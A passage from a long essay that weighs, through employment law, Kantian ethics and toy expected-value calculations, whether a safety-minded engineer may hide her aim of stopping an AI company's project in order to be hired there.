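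Nobody disputed that the reporters had lied to get hired by Food Lion. But under the law of both states, a lie is fraud only if the victim is harmed by reasonably relying on it. Food Lion claimed nearly $2,000 for the cost of hiring and training two people who soon left. Under its own application forms, either side could end the employment at any time, for any reason, so it could not reasonably have counted on their staying. It also wanted back the $487.73 it had paid them in wages, but the judges ruled that the reporters had earned the money by turning up and doing their tasks. One supervisor had said that Dale would "make a good meat wrapper", and another recommended rehiring Barnett if she ever came back.

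The Fourth Circuit upheld the disloyalty verdict. The judges noted that North Carolina law "implies a promise" by every employee to serve the employer faithfully, and South Carolina has a similar rule. This promise is close to the hidden clause in the LessWrong thread, but the court also recognised that an employee can perform the assigned tasks adequately and still be disloyal, a distinction neither side of the thread quite made. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (1999) summarised the ruling as requiring the reporters to promote Food Lion's interests once it had hired them, even though they also worked for ABC. Their filming was also trespass, because it went beyond their permission to be in the non-public parts of the stores.

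The legal force of this promise remains doubtful. Neither state's highest court had ruled on such facts, so the federal judges were predicting what those courts would do. Two years later, in *Dalton v. Camp*, the Supreme Court of North Carolina held that disloyalty can justify dismissing an employee but does not by itself give the employer grounds to sue. Mira's case also differs because Dale and Barnett were acting for a second employer whose interests opposed Food Lion's, while nobody is paying Mira to oppose the project.

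### Lying to get a job on a farm

Some American states have made it a crime to get into farms by deception, mostly in response to undercover films of animal cruelty. The Animal Legal Defense Fund, an advocacy group, challenged several of these laws as violations of free speech, and two federal appeals courts reached nearly opposite conclusions.

In *ALDF v. Wasden* (2018), the Ninth Circuit considered an Idaho law passed after activists released a secretly filmed video of a dairy. The judges struck down its bans on lying to enter a farm and on filming there without the owner's consent. They upheld the part that made it a crime to obtain a farm job by misrepresentation with intent to cause economic or other injury. They reasoned that a job is a material benefit and that a state may punish people who lie to get one. Because this part required intent to harm, it did not cover applicants who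 merely exaggerated their experience.

The Eighth Circuit ruled the other way on an Iowa law in *ALDF v. Reynolds* (2021). It upheld the ban on gaining access to a farm under false pretences, because this infringes the owner's right to decide who comes in. But it struck down the clause on job applications, which covered any knowingly false statement by an applicant who intended to do something the owner had not authorised. The clause applied even to lies that could not have affected the decision to hire, such as an applicant's boast about how much they exercise. Iowa had meanwhile passed a narrower law, which covers people who intend harm and whose deception matters to the decision, and the same court upheld it in 2024.

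The two courts disagree less than the 2018 and 2021 results suggest. Both now accept that a state may punish someone who lies about something that matters to the employer in order to get a job and do harm. Version D of Mira's application, followed by obstruction, would fit that description if the company were a dairy. Version B would not, because she makes no false statement in it. These laws do not cover software companies, but the elements they combine, a lie that matters and an intention to injure, still help in judging her case.

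### What other reformers can borrow

All these rulings treat a hidden purpose, poor work and harm to the employer as separate matters. A salt can have a hidden purpose and still be a good electrician. A lazy electrician may have no hidden purpose, and the usual remedy is to dismiss them. Dale and Barnett wrapped meat and served customers well enough, but the judges found them disloyal for what they did with their cameras. If Mira stays silent at the interview, works hard and argues openly, she has only her hidden purpose to justify. If she obstructs, doing her visible work well will not excuse it.

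In the United States, Congress gave employees a right to organise. An employer cannot require them to give up that right as part of the job, even if it considers organising disloyal, and it cannot turn applicants away for belonging to a union. A salt who says nothing about the union is therefore withholding a fact that the employer had no right to use against them. The U.S. Supreme Court did not hold that workers may hide any purpose they think important, so salting is not a precedent for concealed joining in general.

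Mira's plan is different, because an AI company may usually refuse to hire an engineer for wanting to stop its main project, just as a brewery may refuse a brewer who wants to close it. If she joined to organise her fellow engineers over their pay and conditions, the Act would protect her as it protects electricians. But it generally does not cover a campaign to end a product on the grounds that it endangers the public. Whistleblower laws would not protect her plan either, since they cover people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing and give nobody a right to be hired under a false impression.

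She might object that the law has its priorities wrong. If it lets people keep quiet to win better wages, surely it should let them keep quiet to prevent a catastrophe. But the law can't settle whether her silence is ethical. Food Lion won only two dollars because it could prove so little loss, and a person can wrong somebody badly without causing them any loss. The Iowa clause failed because it covered too many lies, not because the judges found those lies honourable. And Idaho could lawfully prosecute an investigator who lied to get a job at a dairy and meant to damage its business by exposing cruelty, though many people would still admire the investigator.

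Salting has one moral advantage over Mira's plan that does not depend on how important the cause is. Every non-union contractor in the United States can know that an applicant may be an organiser, because Congress made the rule in public and the courts have published its limits. A contractor that hires one therefore loses nothing it was entitled to expect. It can also influence the outcome by putting its case to its workers before they decide whether they want a union. Mira would be relying on an exemption she had granted herself without the company's knowledge. She could hardly deny the same exemption to an engineer who thought safety research was the real danger and hid this to get a job on the safety team.

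## What does Kant's ethics say about concealed joining?

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant observed that people who break a moral rule seldom want it abolished. They want everyone else to keep it while they make an exception for themselves, perhaps only this once. Kant is the best-known deontologist and one of the strictest writers on lying. He certainly rejects version D of Mira's application, but his view of silence is less clear, so he might not reject every version except A. Some of his modern followers also defend lies that he condemned.

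### The false promise

In Kant's ethics, a maxim is the principle a person acts on, including the act, its circumstances and its purpose. Under his universal law test, a person should act only on a maxim they could also will as a law for everybody.

In Kant's main example, a man needs a loan that he knows he can't repay, but nobody will lend to him unless he promises repayment. His maxim is to borrow when he is short of money and to promise repayment, although he knows it will never happen. He then has to imagine that everyone in need does the same. Lenders wouldn't believe such promises and would laugh at them, so nobody could get a loan by making one. The man cannot consistently will both his own trick and a world in which everybody uses it, because the trick works only if other people mostly mean what they promise.

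Kant's test does not depend on whether others will actually copy the false promise. He admits that such a promise may turn out well for the person who makes it, and he distinguishes being truthful out of duty from being truthful out of worry about the consequences. The promise is wrong even if nobody finds out and no lender grows more suspicious. Kant would therefore ask whether Mira's plan depends on others not following her example, whereas a consequentialist would ask how many people will follow it.

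Some maxims fail in another way. A well-off man might resolve never to help anyone. Kant thinks a world of such people could exist, but the man cannot will it, because he will sometimes need help himself.

### Running the test on Mira

Suppose Mira acts on the maxim "To get a job the firm would otherwise refuse me, I will hide my aim of changing the firm." If every applicant with such an aim hid it, interviewers would soon know. They would have little reason to ask whether applicants supported the project, because all of them would say yes. In version D, Mira lies to win the interviewer's confidence, but her lie would fail if everyone followed her maxim.

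So far Mira looks like the false borrower, but a lender who can't trust promises can keep the money, whereas a company has to hire somebody. In the earlier example, ten of a thousand applicants secretly oppose the project. If all ten hide it, the interviewer learns nothing by asking, but each applicant is still 99 per cent likely not to be an opponent. He may hire on skill alone, and Mira may get in. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, takes the universal law test to be whether an action could be everyone's method of achieving its purpose. Concealment perhaps could be, as long as opponents are rare. Mira's lie would no longer persuade anyone, but it would still spare her the refusal that the truth would bring, though a Kantian should be uneasy about a verdict that depends on how many opponents there are.

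Mira does worse when asked whether she could will that everyone act on her principle. She would have to accept that anyone may hide a wish to redirect an organisation in order to join it, even if it is one of the regulators, safety teams or campaigns she is counting on to make AI safe. She needs some organisations to be able to choose people who share their purpose, much as the man in Kant's example who never helps anyone will one day need help. This seems the stronger of the two objections, because it applies even if concealment would still work when everyone practised it.

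### Choosing the description

Mira will say that her maxim is narrower than this, because she would hide her aim only "to get a job at a company whose project could kill everyone, and which would refuse me if it knew". That maxim does not cover the regulators or the safety teams. She may well be able to will that everybody hide their aims from companies like that.

But people can make any act pass by putting enough detail into the maxim. If Mira's maxim applied only to engineers called Mira who apply on a Tuesday, she could hide whatever she liked, since hardly anybody else would be in her circumstances. Kantians reply that Kant defines a maxim as the principle on which a person actually acts, rather than a description chosen afterwards to suit the case. A detail therefore belongs in Mira's maxim only if it makes a difference to what she would do. If she would be just as ready to deceive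 a company whose product merely put people out of work, the danger to everyone's life is not part of her maxim, even if she cites it in her defence.

A maxim also describes the circumstances as the person sees them. Kleingeld, in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'* (2020), gives the example of a woman at a music festival who sits in the dark on what she thinks is a large bag but is actually a man who has drunk himself into a coma. Kleingeld argues that Kant's principle applies to the woman's own reasoning, in which she is using a bag, even though an onlooker might say that she is using the man as a seat.

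The same approach makes things harder for Mira. She acts on her belief that the project could kill everyone, so the universal law covers everyone who sincerely believes this about an organisation, including a man who takes a job at a vaccine factory because he thinks the vaccine will wipe out humanity. She can add that her belief rests on good evidence, but he will say the same about his. If she wants the narrow maxim, she has to accept concealment by people she thinks are deluded.

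Narrowing the maxim makes it easier to will, but it also makes concealment less likely to work once everyone acts on it. Under the broad maxim, opponents are spread across all employers, whereas under the narrow one they all apply to a few AI companies, which would have strong reason to investigate their applicants.

### Could the interviewer agree to it?

Kant stated his basic principle in several ways. One of them, the formula of humanity, requires us always to treat humanity, in ourselves or in anyone else, as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" matters because people can use each other without doing wrong. A householder uses a mason to get a house, and the mason uses the householder to get money. The false borrower does wrong the lender, Kant explains, because the lender cannot possibly agree to what the borrower is doing to him.

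The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who applied this idea to hunger in *A Kantian Approach to Famine Relief*, held that to use others as mere means is to draw them into a plan "to which they could not in principle consent". Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2022*, which quote this line, give the example of someone who gets a bottle by falsely promising to pay for it. The plan works only if the seller doesn't know what the buyer intends.

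Korsgaard explains why consent is impossible in such a case, not just unlikely. If a lender sees through the false promise but hands over the money because she wants the borrower to have it anyway, she is giving him a present or pretending to accept his promise. Nobody can knowingly accept a false promise as a promise. Similarly, an interviewer who guessed Mira's aim and hired her anyway would be knowingly hiring an opponent, much as in version A. Mira may think he wouldn't mind if he knew, since he worries about AI too, but even if she is right, she hasn't let him decide in versions C and D.

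Derek Parfit, as Kleingeld describes him, read Kant differently, as asking whether people could rationally consent, whatever they would actually say. A heavy man on a footbridge could rationally agree to die to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, so pushing him off would not use him merely as a means. Parfit thought this implication was a reason to reject Kant's principle, but Mira might welcome it. If she is right about the project, the interviewer is in danger along with everyone else, and he could rationally agree to a lie that saved his life. Kleingeld objects that Kant never permits theft or false promises on the ground that the victim could rationally have agreed. Parfit's reading would also make it easy for anyone with a frightening theory to justify deceiving people for their own good.

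Mira would be deceiving people as well as a company, so she also could not defend herself by saying that a company is not a rational being and has no humanity to respect. The interviewer, who may be a junior engineer with no say over the project, has to form a judgement of her. In Korsgaard's account, a liar treats another person's reason like a machine and looks for the right levers. Once Mira is hired, her manager will make plans that rely on her, and her colleagues will give her their time. They will soon know what she thinks if she does her work and argues openly. But if she obstructs, she needs them to misunderstand her every day, and she will most deceive the colleagues she works beside, who may have had no part in the decisions she objects to.

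Kleingeld's standard is stricter than O'Neill's. On her reading, Kant required people to make it a principle to use others only with their actual consent. Some of her evidence concerns employment. In lectures he gave while writing the *Groundwork*, Kant reportedly said of a servant under contract that "he must also will it". This protects the servant, but employees use their employers too. Kleingeld argues that people genuinely consent only if they know which end they are to serve and how. Mira means to use the company's salary, access and meetings to get its project stopped, and nobody there knows this.

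That seems to condemn version B along with C and D, though perhaps too quickly. An interviewer who asks only about code may have decided to hire whoever writes it best. Korsgaard accepts that people can agree to remain uninformed, which is different from agreeing to be deceived. If Mira intends only to argue, the interviewer may have consented to that by not asking. But he has not consented to obstruction, since hiring someone to do a job does not include letting them stop it from being done. Kleingeld leaves open whether consent to a general policy extends to each application of it, and whether the milder form of version B is permissible depends on the answer.

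### Could she announce it?

Kant proposed another test in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), an essay on how states could end war permanently. By this test, an action that affects other people's rights is unjust if the person could not make its maxim public without defeating its purpose. One of Kant's examples is a state that has promised to help another but thinks it may break the promise if its own survival is at stake. If it announced this principle, other states would avoid allying with it. Sissela Bok's later test of public justification is similar.

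Mira cannot announce that she is about to hide her aim, but this proves little, because nobody can announce a surprise party to the guest of honour either. It is fairer to ask whether she could announce a general policy that people who think a company's project could kill everyone may hide this to get a job there. If she did, companies would probably check applicants' pasts more carefully and watch new recruits more closely, which would make concealment harder but perhaps not impossible.

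Salting has continued even though it is publicly known, largely because the law stops contractors from acting on what they know. Mira has no such protection. If she announces the policy, the company can respond to it, and she hides her aim to prevent that.

The essay also contains a closer parallel to signing an employment contract while planning to obstruct the work. Under the first article of Kant's imagined treaty, a peace agreement is not valid if one side secretly keeps back grounds for a future war, because it is then only a truce. Mira's contract would be much the same if she signed it intending to obstruct the project as soon as she had access. If she means to do the work and argue, she is keeping back an opinion, which she can share with her manager on the first day.

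However, the publicity test favours the powerful. Kant noticed that a plan can survive announcement and still be unjust, because people with overwhelming power have no need to hide what they intend. So a company that openly says it will build superintelligence has not shown that doing so is permissible. People with little power often cannot safely be so open. Kant accepted this even in the harsh case of rebellion against a tyrant. He thought that a people who depose a tyrant do him no injustice, but that their rebellion is still illegitimate because they could not have announced a right to rebel when they founded the state. Anyone who admires conspirators against tyrants has reason to doubt that Mira's need for secrecy settles whether her plan is wrong.

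### The murderer who asks for your friend

In a 1796 pamphlet, the French politician Benjamin Constant argued that a German philosopher's view of lying would make society impossible. The editor of a German translation identified the philosopher as Kant, who replied the next year with *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy*. In the case they discussed, a murderer asks whether your friend, whom he is hunting, is hiding in your house. Constant thought that people owe the truth only to those who have a right to it. Kant held that if you cannot avoid answering, you must answer truthfully. *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* (Timmermann, 2025) says that nothing else Kant wrote has done more to scare students off his moral theory, and that interpreters have called the essay "grotesque" and "morally perverse".

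Kant thinks that lying to the murderer wrongs humanity in general, even if the murderer himself has no complaint. Contracts depend on people being able to believe one another's declarations, and a liar does what he can to make declarations unbelievable. This argument applies rather well to Mira, who in version D would be using a false declaration to get a contract.

Kant adds that liars are responsible for what follows from their lies. In his example, you tell the murderer that your friend is out, not knowing that your friend really has slipped out. The murderer leaves, meets your friend in the street and kills him. Kant says that you may justly be blamed for the death, because if you had told the truth, the neighbours might have caught the murderer while he searched the house. Korsgaard explains that people who appeal honestly to another person's reason have done their part and leave the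 rest to that person, whereas liars try to settle the outcome themselves and so are responsible for it.

Kant would hold Mira responsible if she lied to get the job and her excellent safety work gave the company the confidence to release a dangerous system. If she told the truth, and the company rejected her and built the system without her, he would hold the company responsible. In the case of the murderer at the door, Korsgaard thinks it grotesque to say only that one has told the truth and the rest is not one's responsibility. Many people would think the same of an engineer who could have prevented a catastrophe by lying but told the truth to keep her conscience clear.

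The condition that the answer be unavoidable leaves some room for silence. Kant's householder has to say yes or no, while Mira can decline a question or withdraw her application. Korsgaard points out that Kant was more lenient in his earlier lectures, where he allowed a person to use a lie as "a weapon of defense" against people who would abuse his honesty, but only if silence would not protect him. Mira is not defending herself against the interviewer, whom she chose to approach.

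### Korsgaard's two levels

Korsgaard argues from Kant's own tests that one may lie to the murderer. A murderer who asks a householder about his victim presumably hides why he wants to know. Even if everybody lied to murderers in this position, the lie would still work, because the murderer would believe that the householder had taken him for an ordinary visitor. Lying to a deceiver to counteract the deception can therefore be a universal practice, and people could even announce it in advance. By deceiving the householder, the murderer has put himself in what Korsgaard calls a "morally unprotected position".

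The formula of humanity gives a different result, because nobody can agree to be lied to, not even a murderer. Korsgaard deals with the conflict by borrowing an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who separated the principles for a society where everyone acts justly from those for dealing with injustice. In everyday life, people should live up to the formula of humanity. When that would make them tools of evil, they may treat it as a goal to work towards, and it still helps them choose the least objectionable way of resisting. They may never violate the universal law test. Someone who tells a lie that passes this test can be right to do so and still regret it.

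Korsgaard rejects the rule that people may lie whenever the truth would have terrible results, because it leaves them to judge for themselves how terrible is terrible enough, and because the same reasoning soon excuses lies that prevent smaller harms. She permits lying to the murderer because of the murderer's methods. She says her argument does not allow people to lie to someone just because they think that person's purposes are bad. So the number of lives at stake cannot by itself make Mira's lie permissible. If something else did, the duty to help others would give her a strong reason to tell it.

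Pruss disputes the first step. He argues in *Kantian Maxims and Lying* that the universal law test also commits Kant to the view that lying is always wrong. If he is right, Korsgaard's lower level permits no lies either, and Mira could not use it to defend version D.

### Is an AI company like the murderer?

In a footnote, Korsgaard considers a murderer who announces what he has come for. If everyone lied to such people, he would expect a lie, so her argument no longer permits one. The householder may only refuse to answer, unless the murderer forces an answer out of him. A company that tells recruits that it is building superintelligence, that this could go terribly wrong, and that it wants their help is similarly open. It may be doing something terrible, but it has not deceived Mira about it, and she can refuse to answer or walk away at any time.

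A second company promises the public and its recruits that it will stop if its tests reveal a serious danger. Its leaders have privately decided to carry on regardless, and Mira has learned this from a friend who works there. The leaders assume that applicants believe the promise, so they would go on trusting them. Korsgaard's argument might therefore permit Mira to lie.

But the interviewer may believe the promise himself, in which case Mira would be lying to another of the leaders' victims. The householder's lie also defeats the murderer's deception directly, because the murderer needs an honest answer to find his victim. Mira's lie only gets her a job, and she would have to do something more to counter the company's false promise. Korsgaard also discusses a philanthropist who pretends to be conducting a survey in order to find people who deserve his money. Her argument would permit someone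 who knew this to lie to him, but she thinks it better to tell him that they know what he is doing. She would confront the murderer in the same way if that worked on murderers. Confronting a company might work, because Mira's friend could take the evidence to a regulator.

People who joined such a company in good faith have a better case than Mira, who has given it nothing yet. If the company got four years of Ana's work by lying about what the work was for, it has used her honesty for an end she never chose. Korsgaard thinks people owe it to themselves not to let others use their honesty for evil. Ana could appeal to that duty, though she could also meet it by resigning.

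Mira's methods may resemble the murderer's more than the company's do. In another footnote, Korsgaard counts it as deception when a questioner relies on what people will assume about his reasons and thinks they would refuse to answer if they knew the truth. An interviewer assumes that applicants don't want the project to fail. If Mira relies on this assumption and believes he would turn her away if he knew her motive, her silence in version B is deception by the same standard.

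This explains how she differs from the applicant who wants the health insurance, since no sensible employer would refuse him for that. But a salt also expects that the employer would refuse her if it knew her motive, so the standard seems right only where the employer would be entitled to refuse.

### When other people corrupt honesty

Tamar Schapiro's *Kantian rigorism and mitigating circumstances* (2006) offers Kantians a different way to handle evil. It argues that actions can be right or wrong in themselves and yet become corrupted when circumstances are far from ideal. *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms* applies this idea to climate change and describes how other people's betrayals can turn otherwise decent actions into complicity. A householder who answers the murderer truthfully is honest in form, but the murderer has turned the answer into help with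 a killing.

Candour at an interview normally lets both sides find out whether they want to work together. Suppose a company invites applicants to share worries about safety, then rejects everyone who does. A candid applicant then helps the company keep its critics out. Schapiro's approach would give Mira a reason to keep her worries to herself at such a company, and perhaps to go further, however dangerous or harmless the project was. But only an actual betrayal corrupts candour, and Mira so far merely fears that the company will reject her. Carlsmith published his worries about Anthropic and was still hired.

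The philosopher Michael Cholbi objects that once others have broken the rules, nothing is left to limit the response. Saarloos (2018), in *Kantian Rigorism Revised*, calls this the "anything-goes objection" and defends Schapiro against it. Anyone who used Schapiro's approach to defend Mira would need a similar defence, because she could easily claim too much. A company that punishes candour about safety may have released applicants from telling it their opinions, but its engineers still have a duty to report test results truthfully, since their colleagues, and eventually the public, depend on those reports.

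### What a Kantian can say of the four applications

Version A passes all of Kant's tests because the interviewer knows what Mira wants and can hire her or refuse. If she promised to do no more than argue and later began to obstruct in secret, the deception would start then.

A Kantian will normally condemn version D. Kant himself would condemn it in every case. Korsgaard might allow an exception if Mira's lie counteracted a deception by the person she was lying to, but that would excuse very few applicants.

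Version C is not a lie in Kant's sense, which Timmermann describes as asserting what one does not believe to be true, so the prohibition in the 1797 essay does not apply to it. It still violates the formula of humanity, because the interviewer cannot agree to a misleading answer any more than to a false one. Korsgaard thinks that Kant's objection applies even to someone who tidies up an anecdote to get the reaction they want. A Kantian can agree with Webber that misleading people damages one's credibility less than lying to them does, and still say that Mira has treated the interviewer's reason as a tool.

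Kantians disagree about Version B. If Mira intends to obstruct, her silence is wrong for much the same reason as a false promise, because she accepts the job without meaning to do it. If she intends to work well and argue, O'Neill's test may allow her silence, while Kleingeld's demand for actual consent and Korsgaard's footnote both count against it. A good deal also depends on whether Mira thinks the company would hire her even if it knew her motive. If she does, she has much less reason to stay silent, but her silence is not a way to avoid being refused, and her case is close to that of the applicant who wants the health insurance.

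## What does hiding the motive gain over stating it?

Kant would condemn a lie at Mira's interview however much good came of it. A consequentialist has to ask how much more good Mira would do by hiding her motive than by taking her best alternative. She could apply and state her aim, work on AI safety somewhere else, or keep her present job and not apply. Comparing her plan with doing nothing isn't enough, because almost any plan looks good next to that.

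### What Mira has to estimate

An engineer considering such a job has to estimate her chance of getting it, which is presumably higher if she hides her aim, and the influence she would have once inside. She has to weigh these against the harm the job itself does, because a good engineer speeds up a dangerous project even if she dislikes it. How much harm she adds depends on whom the company would otherwise have hired. If she hides her motive, she must also consider the chance that somebody finds out and the damage that would do. She also gives up whatever useful work she would have done elsewhere.

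80,000 Hours is unconvinced by the common argument that taking a harmful job does no extra harm because somebody else would take it. A company that offers Mira the job presumably expects her to do it better than its next choice. Frontier companies also seem short of good people, judging by how much they pay and how fast they hire, so her arrival probably means more work gets done.

The harm varies a lot with the role. According to 80,000 Hours, the great majority of jobs at these companies, including those in sales, fundraising and recruitment, mainly speed up the technology. It makes an exception for work aimed directly at reducing the danger, such as safety research or protecting models from theft. Some critics doubt even that exception, because research on making a model do what people want also makes the model easier to sell. A job can also change, and 80,000 Hours had heard of companies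 suggesting other roles to people who had applied for safety work. If that happened to Mira after she had stated her aim, she could turn the other role down by reminding the company why she came, whereas hiding her aim would leave her needing another excuse.

### An invented example

None of the numbers in this example comes from data. One unit is the good done by one serious safety test that the company would otherwise have skipped. Suppose for now that the job does no harm and that Mira has nothing useful to do elsewhere.

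If she states her aim, she has a 0.3 chance of getting the job. Once inside, she can argue for what she believes, and she does 4 units of good before she leaves. The expected value of applying openly is

0.3 × 4 = 1.2

If she hides her aim, her chance of getting the job rises to 0.5, but her influence falls to 3 units because she can't argue for her real view. There is also a 0.3 chance that the company finds out. That would cost 2 units, since her manager would drop some of the work she had championed and colleagues would doubt her earlier warnings. The expected value is

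0.5 × (3 − 0.3 × 2) = 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2

So the two plans come out equal, even though hiding her aim raises her chance of getting the job by two-thirds, from 0.3 to 0.5. Concealment needs that whole increase to break even, because each open hiring is worth 4 units and each concealed hiring only 2.4, and 4 divided by 2.4 is about 1.67.

Changing one number at a time tips the balance:

| Change to the example | Open | Concealed |
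|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Open chance of getting the job is 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Open chance of getting the job is 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Chance of discovery is 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Discovery costs 5 units | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Concealed influence is 4 units | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Concealed influence is 1 unit | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Mira's chance of getting the job if she states her aim matters a lot, but it is the number she knows least about. If she underestimates it, she will hide a motive the company might have tolerated.

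We can now add the harm and the outside work back in. Suppose Mira would do 1 unit more harm in the job than the engineer the company would otherwise have hired, and would do 2 units of good outside the company if her application failed.

Applying openly: 0.3 × (4 − 1) + 0.7 × 2 = 2.3

Working outside without applying: 2

Applying with a hidden motive: 0.5 × (2.4 − 1) + 0.5 × 2 = 1.7

The open application is now the best choice, and the concealed one is worse than not applying, because concealment makes Mira more likely to get the job, where she would do the harm and give up her outside work. If she has no useful work outside, both applications are better than not applying, with the open one scoring 0.9 and the concealed one 0.7. Concealment comes out ahead only if the person who would otherwise get the job would do more harm than Mira. If the other engineer would do 1 unit more harm, and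 Mira had no useful work outside, concealment would score 1.7 and openness 1.5.

Outside work is probably worth a good deal to someone like Mira. Anyone a frontier company would hire as a researcher can probably do good research elsewhere, and 80,000 Hours lists government institutes in the United States and Britain, think tanks, universities and non-profit research groups that want such people.

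In some versions of the example, a mixed plan does better than either hiding the motive throughout or stating it from the start. Mira could say nothing about her aim at the interview, as in version B, and tell her manager in the first week. She would have the higher chance of getting the job and would soon have the influence of someone who can speak freely. The company would certainly find out, but from her. If its annoyance reduced the value of her joining by 1 unit, the plan would be worth 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5. It would beat the original 1.2 as long as the reduction was less than 1.6. On these numbers, if she conceals her aim to get the job, her most promising option is to disclose it soon after she starts.

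This all assumes that Mira means to argue. If she means to obstruct, she has almost no chance of being hired after stating her motive, so hiding it easily beats stating it, and she has to compare hiding it with working from outside. Discovery would also do much more harm, because the company would have reason to distrust everything she had worked on, including any safety work. The example also leaves out how her discovery would affect other applicants who share her fears, which may be the largest harm.

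### Why a hidden view may carry less weight

Some people will think that, contrary to the example, Mira would have more influence if she hid her motive. Colleagues can dismiss a declared opponent's objections as predictable, and they may leave her out of important meetings. An engineer who seems to support the project may get a better hearing when she objects to one part of it, at least if she objects rarely and is usually right.

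But Mira wants the project dropped, and she can't persuade anyone to drop it without saying that they should. Each time she argues for this, she reveals more of the view she is hiding. If she raises only smaller objections, she is safer, but nobody hears her main argument. Her influence and her risk of discovery therefore tend to rise together. Suppose she argued as freely as an open opponent and had the full 4 units of influence, but the chance that someone worked out why she had come rose to 0.9. Her plan would be worth 0.5 × (4 − 0.9 × 2) = 1.1, slightly less than before.

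She would also find it hard to get help. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris suggests that people outside a reckless company should do research that its few worried employees can use, because there will be far more worried people outside than inside. Outsiders can't easily help her if they don't know she is there. She could tell a few of them, but then she would have to trust them to keep her secret.

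80,000 Hours guesses that a critic inside a company should spend almost all of her working time on doing the job well, because suggestions count for far more when they come from a high performer. It adds that arguing badly can do harm by making the case for caution look weak. Whether or not she hid her motive, Mira would therefore have to earn her influence by being very good at work she thinks is dangerous. If she quietly did less than she could, she would reduce the harm but lose the standing she needs to be heard.

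### Do insiders change AI companies?

Most of the evidence is anecdotes and informed guesses. The 80,000 Hours guide, now more than two years old, advises readers that influencing a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job there, though it can be a bonus for people whose work is useful anyway. The guide says that internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignations will in many cases probably make no difference and could backfire, but that employees who discuss the risks with colleagues may help create a more careful culture. It draws on three surveys of people 80,000 Hours considers knowledgeable, but nobody surveyed had counted how often insiders changed a decision.

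One encouraging example of openness concerns a company rather than an employee. In the summer of 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied the development of stronger models to safety measures, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar policies over the following year. Anthropic could influence its rivals this way because they could read its policy.

The departures from OpenAI in the spring of 2024 are less encouraging. The company had publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI, but the team reportedly did not receive it. Several well-known senior members left, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Mira would have neither their reputation and seniority nor a public promise to cite.

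Brookings gives a reason to expect more from employees. The skills needed to build frontier models take years to acquire, so companies can't quickly replace the people who have them. It adds that employees have less ego at stake than leaders in changing their minds, and hear more from critics. But employees who are hard to replace get most of their power from being able to refuse or leave, and that works only when managers know what they object to. Mira could threaten to resign unless the company dropped the project, but she would have to say why.

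Even open pressure from a large group can fail. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand people at the two companies urged their employers to resist the U.S. military's push to loosen limits on its use of AI. OpenAI still took on military work that Anthropic had refused.

An insider may gain knowledge even if she gains no power. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, by Buck and Anders, gives a median guess that working inside is as informative as a crystal ball that sees two and a half months ahead. That could matter in such a fast-moving field, but Mira could pass on little of what she learned without breaking her duty of confidentiality.

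Mira might plan to stay quiet and raise the alarm if she saw something terrible, but companies are likely to keep their most sensitive information for senior people, some of whom are already worried. A whistleblower can also usually act only once, because even a company that isn't allowed to fire her can move her away from sensitive work. She will therefore be tempted to wait for better evidence until it is too late. There may also be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders. A test result that alarms Mira may look ambiguous to a politician.

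### The case against joining at all

Some critics think that working inside an organisation gives a person almost no influence over it. Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, told safety-minded employees to quit. Elmore had supported placing safety people at OpenAI in 2016, when the companies were small and somebody might still have set their standards. Elmore argued that by 2025 one more recruit could not influence a company of a thousand people that had duties to investors and was competing with rivals, and that the company would influence the recruit instead.

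The companies have grown since then. In July 2026, LinkedIn listed roughly 10,500 people at OpenAI and 5,600 at Anthropic, so one engineer is now a much smaller part of either company.

Elmore thought that almost nothing would change at the companies if all the safety-minded staff left, and that by staying they lost the ability to speak freely. They may have signed agreements not to speak, want to remain employable, or want to avoid embarrassing friends. Elmore thought they would achieve more by speaking publicly and adding to outside pressure. On this argument, Mira would lose even more by hiding her motive, because she could not tell her colleagues what she thinks either.

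Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that working at a frontier company can give people a better platform, because they learn more and the public can see that they know the subject. He thought that a Google DeepMind paper on safety and security, for example, would have had much less effect on public debate if it had come from an unaffiliated group. Another commenter listed further benefits of working inside, such as steering the company at a critical time and influencing other employees, but allowed that the costs might outweigh them. However, people benefit from the platform only if they use it to speak. If Mira has appeared to support the project for three years, then when she speaks out, people will learn both that she opposes it and that she hid her opposition.

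A third commenter asked why the salaries are so high if these employees aren't really helping. Another replied that employees can help build profitable AI without making the company more careful or solving the hard problems of safety. If so, Mira's job would do considerable harm while giving her little influence.

Doubts about influence count against both kinds of application, but more heavily against concealment, because the expected loss from discovery stays the same while the benefit shrinks. If the influence in the first example is halved, the open application is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and the concealed one is worth 0.5 × (1.5 − 0.6) = 0.45. If the job also does 1 unit of harm, the open application is still worth 0.3, but the concealed one falls slightly below zero.

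### What Carlsmith got by being open

Carlsmith's public statement before he joined Anthropic also gave him practical advantages that a hidden opponent would lack. He worried that working there would restrict what he could say, so he settled the terms in advance. He needs the company's approval to write publicly about his work there. On everything else, including AI, he may write freely as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informally up to date. He said that if this arrangement stopped him from writing as he wished, that would be a strong reason to leave.

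Mira could not ask for such terms without explaining why she wanted them.

He also worried that joining would signal more approval of Anthropic than he felt and encourage people to trust it too much, so he listed his disagreements. He thinks he is considerably more worried than most people there that AI might pursue goals its makers never intended, and he suspects he would push harder for regulation. He also wrote that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and that he wished he were more confident that it would. If Mira joins without stating her disagreements, outsiders will reasonably take her for a supporter. She should count that as part of the harm her job does.

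His statement is weak evidence about influence because he wrote it before he started and could report only what he hoped to do. He was unsure whether going was right, and said he aspired to admit it and leave if he came to think it was a mistake.

### What more than a thousand employees could say in public

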